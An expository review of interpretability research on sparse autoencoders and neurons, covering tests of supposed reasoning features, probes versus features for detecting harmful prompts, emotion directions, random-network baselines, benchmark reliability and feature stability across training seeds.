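In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish features that respond to reasoning from those that respond to its wording. They proposed that a genuine reasoning feature should fire on reasoning, even when the argument is reworded, but not on other text that contains the same phrases.

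For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They identified the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages, and measured how many standard deviations its average activation rose. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the largest effect.

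Across the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. That range includes small effects. Averaging the counts gives a more informative breakdown:

| Rise in activation after inserting words | Average share of features |
|---|---|
| Large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

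Results also varied between models. In two Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of the features showed a large effect.

The altered text resembles real reasoning more closely by mean activation than by median. For the features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on real reasoning, so the inserted words accounted for 94% of the difference. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the words accounted for only 36%. A few words can activate many of these features, but they don't reproduce the full effect of reasoning text on a typical feature in that layer.

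Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had hardly responded to inserted words. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top words and examples and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that raises the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning examples
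- a rewrite of one of those examples, with the same argument, that keeps the feature below 5% of that level.

Gemini had up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three of each kind. It then used the results to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, nor any of 117 more from three other models. Many of the features responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

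The rewrites are the strongest evidence, because a feature for reasoning should still activate when the same argument is reworded. But a search for counterexamples can show that they exist without measuring how common they are. Ten rounds of deliberate searching might also turn up counterexamples to labels that are good enough for ordinary use. Running the same procedure on the Arabic script feature, or another with a well-supported label, would show how hard the test is to pass.

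The choice of candidates also made failure likely. One of the two reasoning datasets consists of mathematics problems, and the comparison text came from the general web, so a feature for mathematical language or formal prose could easily rank in the top 100. Ma and colleagues also tested the autoencoder that Galichin's team trained, and inserted words affected 77% of the candidates on one dataset and 59% on the other. However, they selected these candidates by their own method, so they did not directly test Galichin's 46 features. They acknowledge that reasoning could involve many features together, or features that respond to both wording and reasoning.

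Their small steering test adds little evidence. Amplifying three features left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. Amplifying one of them cut the score on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the amplification had probably damaged the model's answers in general.

### Why sparsity favours a stable phrase

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for phrases. Suppose that the activations for a piece of reasoning are

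$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one argument to the next, spread at random over many other directions. The penalty on active features charges $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. If all the directions are at right angles, the best sparse copy treats each one separately. It reduces each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

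Suppose the cue and the varying part both have length 1, the varying part is spread over 1,000 directions, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue then falls from 1 to 0.9. The other components are typically about 0.03 in size, well below the cutoff of 0.1, so on average only one or two of the thousand remain. The copy keeps 81% of the cue's squared length and less than 0.2% of the varying part's.

The feature responds to the cue rather than the rest of the argument because only the cue is the same every time. Absorption has a different cause, since it occurs when a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one.

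However, the derivation assumes that only the cue stays the same from one argument to the next. If a model used one consistent direction for, say, checking an earlier step, the penalty would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves "wait". The derivation therefore explains how a phrase could hide a more varied process, but it can't show that reasoning is such a process. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

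*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) cites these results and proposes autoencoders that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. This is promising because one word should have less influence on the representation of a whole passage. The critical test is to remove the words that usually signal a behavior such as backtracking and check whether the chunk feature for it still fires.

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that steering a model's strategy is different from identifying its computation, and that experimenters need to vary the wording independently of the operation the model has to perform. They cite a study of a model learning from rewards, in which researchers could match features to specific quantities in a known learning algorithm. Each of those quantities has a definite value to compare with the feature's activation, whereas "reasoning" does not.

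### Harmful intent and simple probes

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by whether its features recognize something difficult better than a simpler method does. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in 2025 on harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted to know whether a detector would still work on prompts unlike those used to build it.

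The simpler method was a linear probe, like the one used to identify first letters from Gemma's activations, trained on labelled prompts. Such a probe could learn a coincidental pattern in its training examples, such as a few violent words, instead of harmful intent, and then fail on other prompts. If an autoencoder had cleanly isolated harmful intent, a detector built from its features should have done better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

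The features instead did worse than the probes, which Smith and colleagues found were very effective and needed little compute. This result and similar work led the team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of classification tasks. Features sometimes outperformed simple methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods didn't consistently improve results. The researchers also got similar results without features when finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two tasks where features had at first looked useful.

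The results of both studies are evidence against the claim that these dictionaries isolate the concepts people care about better than other methods do. They do not prove that any particular label is wrong. A feature for violent threats could be precise and still miss most harmful prompts, and the relevant information could be spread across many features or lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

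Templeton and colleagues had reported a result that favoured features. For a few concepts, they calculated a difference in means from the same few examples that had led them to a feature. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the feature had worked. The two findings are compatible, since the team cautioned that its result applied to cases like this, with only a handful of examples per concept. Features may be useful for discovering concepts that nobody has labelled, but a probe is better once labelled examples exist.

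### Emotion directions in 2026

Recent work on emotions finds directions by averaging activations, without an autoencoder. In "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model", Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for emotions that respond to situations fitting the emotion and influence the model's preferences. Hong repeated part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B in "Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I" (2026). The model wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. Hong then averaged its activations over each emotion's stories and removed some unrelated variation.

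The detection tests address the problem that Ma and colleagues raised, because they keep emotion words out of the text. Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a child's first steps for "happy". For nine of them, the intended direction was the best match out of 12, whereas guessing would get one right on average.

A second test changed only the number in a sentence. In a sentence about taking a painkiller, raising the dose from 500 to 8,000 milligrams increased the match with "afraid". Across six such sentences and four emotions, the trend went in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. The 24 cases aren't independent, since a sentence that becomes more frightening also becomes less calm. Even so, a detector of emotional vocabulary couldn't produce these trends, because only the number changes.

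To test steering, Hong had Llama choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into ratings. In Claude, adding a positive emotion to an activity had made the model prefer it more. In Llama, the effect had the expected sign for only three of 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with it shifted ratings in the opposite direction (correlation −0.96). But the shifts were tiny, with "content" lowering ratings by 4.6 points on average, while the categories of activity differed by up to 689.

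Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which may make a positive emotion suppress unsafe activities more than it promotes pleasant ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier, smaller run on the same model gave the expected sign for all ten emotions checked. Until someone finds out what changed between the runs, the evidence supports the labels better as descriptions of what the directions detect than as predictions of how they affect Llama's choices.

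## How typical the celebrated examples are

Every neuron and feature covered so far became known because somebody picked it out, so even a perfect test result for one of them doesn't show what other neurons and features are like. Anthropic's May 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet drew the objection that its evidence was a set of cherry-picked proofs of concept, which didn't show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods on practical problems.

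Templeton and colleagues said they chose their first four features for simplicity, and that the goal at that point was "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". The paper's list of key results includes a less careful sentence, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true even if only a handful of features are interpretable, but many readers will take it as a statement about features in general.

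### What one good example can prove

A single example is enough to prove that something exists. Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. One feature that passes its tests is enough to show that it does, even if the feature was hand-picked. Likewise, the 2012 face neuron showed that a network can learn something about faces without labels.

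A chosen example can't show that a method usually works. About 12 million features in the largest Claude dictionary were active. If only one in 10,000 of them were as clear as the bridge feature, the team would still have had 1,200 to choose from. Its four examples could have looked just as good whether one in 10,000 features were that clear or nine in ten. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who needed a feature for a particular purpose, such as detecting insecure code, and had to use whatever was in the dictionary.

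### Random samples of neurons and features

A random sample can tell these two situations apart, and it needn't be large. Goh and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen CLIP neurons and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable, nine (18%) polysemantic and three (6%) unclear. The usual 95% interval for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.12$$

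so the true share of interpretable neurons probably lies between 64% and 88%. That is a good result for CLIP, although judging a neuron interpretable is a much weaker test than the 650 blind labels behind the Trump neuron.

The share of neurons judged monosemantic also depends on how many images the judge sees. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As they raised the number of images from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic, though the share began to level off at around 20 images. This makes sense because almost any two photographs have something in common, and a neuron's second role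 may not appear in the first few images.

Even the top 50 images are only 0.1% of the 50,000 in the study. A neuron like the CLIP one that fires most strongly for African flags but usually responds to people's ethnicity could therefore pass as monosemantic. Dravid and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's judgments had some predictive value. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick out which of ten new images would activate the neuron, and it was right about 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the five correct images ranked just below the top 20 and the other five came from the bottom half, so this test didn't cover moderate activations either.

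Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on text it hadn't seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, on average. The team also read examples for 50 random features and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The features weren't just copies of neurons, since 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

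This answers part of the cherry-picking objection, because it compares whole populations. But most of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons had scored badly, so a feature can do better than a typical neuron and still be far less precise than the bridge feature. The comparison is also of little use for judging the largest dictionary as a whole. About 65% of its 34 million features didn't fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a feature picked at random would usually have no activations to describe.

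### Concepts without a feature

Sampling features can show how many of them make sense, but not how many of the model's concepts have a feature. To measure that, Templeton's team worked in the other direction:

1. They gave Claude a phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. They took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token.
3. Claude wrote a description of what each of the five responds to.
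4. A person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

The team found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs this way, even though Claude could name dozens of streets in many of them. The standard was fairly lenient. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would have narrowly qualified as a Feynman feature.

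Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), and the frequency above which a concept was likely to have a feature was similar in all four. Such a dictionary covers subjects like a famous bridge, a president and a superhero best, so these examples make its coverage look better than it is.

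### What people make of ordinary features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, which used features from six vision models. For each model, the researchers took the three features that contributed most to classifying each of 559 photographs. They left out features that fired on more than a tenth of all image patches. This gave between about 500 and 1,300 features per model, a sample that was not random but was not chosen for clarity either. The final analysis used answers from 377 people.

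Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it fired, and a feature visualization. They then clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to fire. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 is a click on the strongest response. The median score was 79.7 for CLIP and 86 for an ordinary classifier of the same size. People could usually predict roughly where an important feature would fire, which suggests that the typical feature is meaningful. However, the new images were ones on which the feature mattered, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

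Colin and colleagues designed this test because an older one had a flaw. In the older test, people saw images that strongly activated a neuron and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, perhaps by eliminating the image that resembled those that hardly activated the neuron. High scores on the older test therefore overstate how well people understand a typical neuron.

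People's confidence was also a poor guide to how predictable a feature was. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for predicting where a feature fires.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If a score measures what a network has learned, then a network that has learned nothing should score badly. In Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the researchers tried this on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

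| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random weights | Replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread |
| Random weights, original vocabulary | The same, but kept the learned lists of numbers that represent each token |
| Before training | Used the model's own starting weights |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it appeared |

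They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large Llama model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature had fired on the tokens marked in new passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

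A random network can score well because it treats each token consistently. The word "bridge" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and some trace of that list survives the random layers. An autoencoder can turn this trace into a feature that fires on "bridge". The description "the word *bridge*" will predict the feature very well, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. The noise control removes this consistency, which would explain why its scores collapse. Heap and colleagues consider a similar explanation, along with the possibility that random networks make their input sparser, but don't decide between them.

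They also found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, let $q_t$ be the share of its total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

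So a good automated score doesn't prove that a feature reflects anything the model learned, though this doesn't mean the features of trained models are illusions. The bridge feature fires on passages in Chinese, Russian and Greek and on photographs, which share no tokens, so consistent treatment of tokens can't explain it. But most features in a dictionary have only an automatic description and a score, which alone can't rule out that explanation.

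### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They fixed either the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In a third version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for one design on Gemma 2 2B:

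| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature for a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the random baselines match full training, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for recognizing concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. The autoencoder with random directions is clearly worse than full training at editing, and the one that stays near random directions is worse at recognizing concepts. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for recognizing concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are still uncomfortably small, since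 guessing would get half of the concept questions right.

Features in the "near random" version can also move further than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by about 37 degrees, so it can reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to it at the start. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept's exact direction would almost never lie within reach of any feature, but a feature could still turn substantially towards it.

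More importantly, training could still adjust the encoder in that version, and automated interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires. That version scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The firing patterns of ordinary features therefore seem to depend a good deal on training. The results give more reason for caution about directions, because scores on several standard tests barely change when the directions are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the whole method.

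### An audit of the benchmarks

If the usual scores can't separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones, the scores themselves need testing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench. (Chanin had also led the study of absorption, but the audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific fault.) It used three checks:

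- repeating each test on the same autoencoder with different random choices, to see how much the score moved
- following the scores while autoencoders trained, since a good measure should rise
- running the tests on artificial data, where the true features are known.

Two of the six tests did badly. The first removes the features associated with a misleading cue and measures how much this corrects a biased classifier. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary made of the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The second checks whether removing the features for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. At its standard setting, its scores were almost uncorrelated with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. When the tests removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell during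 training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse.

The most reliable test trains small classifiers on a few features at a time, using 113 datasets instead of the original version's five. Even this test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. On several other tests, a different one of four similar autoencoders scored best in each of three training runs.

Automated interpretability, the score most directly about whether a typical feature makes sense, was fairly stable when Chanin repeated the measurement. Two scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 in Korznikov's experiment is close to that threshold, although that experiment used different autoencoders. Chanin couldn't check the score against known features, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. So nobody can say how closely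 a dictionary's average interpretability score tracks its real quality.

### How many features survive a second training run

A different test of a dictionary is to train it again and see which features return. An autoencoder begins with random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two autoencoders saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Features have no fixed order, so the researchers looked for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the greatest total similarity:

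$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \frac{d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one dictionary, and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the other. They paired the features separately using the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

In a small Pythia model, training runs with dictionaries of 32,768 features had 42% of their features in common. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000, only 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

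Many of the features that didn't reappear in the other dictionary were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. A feature that is easy to interpret can therefore reflect a real pattern in the activations and still be in the dictionary by chance.

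The share depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token were less stable than the older ReLU design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement with smaller ReLU dictionaries, but agreement fell as dictionaries grew. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a ReLU autoencoder with 34 million features, so the design suggests it would be more stable, but the size suggests it would be less so.

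Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data already reconstructed the model's activations almost as well, and their automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher, so a researcher could not have told from either measure that the features were still changing.

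More data can't entirely remove the disagreement if several different dictionaries do equally well, because two training runs can settle on different ones however much data they see. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and still found only 42% agreement.

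### Whether the famous units are the stable ones

A defender of the celebrated examples can accept all of this and reply that they belong to the stable part of the dictionary or network. There is some evidence for this. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, features that appeared under more random seeds had better descriptions on average. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to the dictionary's reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that these features fall into groups which together cover the same few dimensions in every run. The information would then be stable even though each run divides it differently, much as one can divide a circle of curve orientations at any point.

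The Arabic script feature, the Trump neuron and the curve detectors all turned up in the other models their discoverers checked.

Dravid and colleagues provide the best evidence about neurons. They compared independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose activations were each other's closest match, which they call Rosetta neurons. In OpenCLIP, GPT-5.4 rated Rosetta neurons monosemantic more often than other neurons, regardless of how many top-activating images it was shown, and the gap was wider in larger models.

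In one experiment, the researchers took two neurons from the same layer of a Pythia model, a Rosetta neuron and an ordinary one, whose top examples both looked like JavaScript code. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. On a score that combines precision and recall, the Rosetta neuron got 0.98 and the ordinary one got 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. Anyone who had read only the top examples could have given both neurons the same name, though this is only one pair.

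The evidence that celebrated features are also the most active ones is weaker. In Korznikov's artificial data, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the features that occurred most often. In real activations, Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired most often tended to reappear under every seed, but many features that appeared in only one dictionary also fired more often than the shared ones. Both studies measured how often features fire, not how strongly.

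Even if the defence is right, the famous units are less typical in larger networks. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would be a third to a half as large. The remaining neurons also became less monosemantic as the models grew, so a well-chosen example is a poorer guide to the rest of a larger network.

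Recurrence elsewhere does not guarantee that a particular celebrated feature is stable. To test the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic would have to train a second autoencoder of the same size on Claude 3 Sonnet with a different seed, then check whether any of the new autoencoder's features fires on the same passages and photographs.
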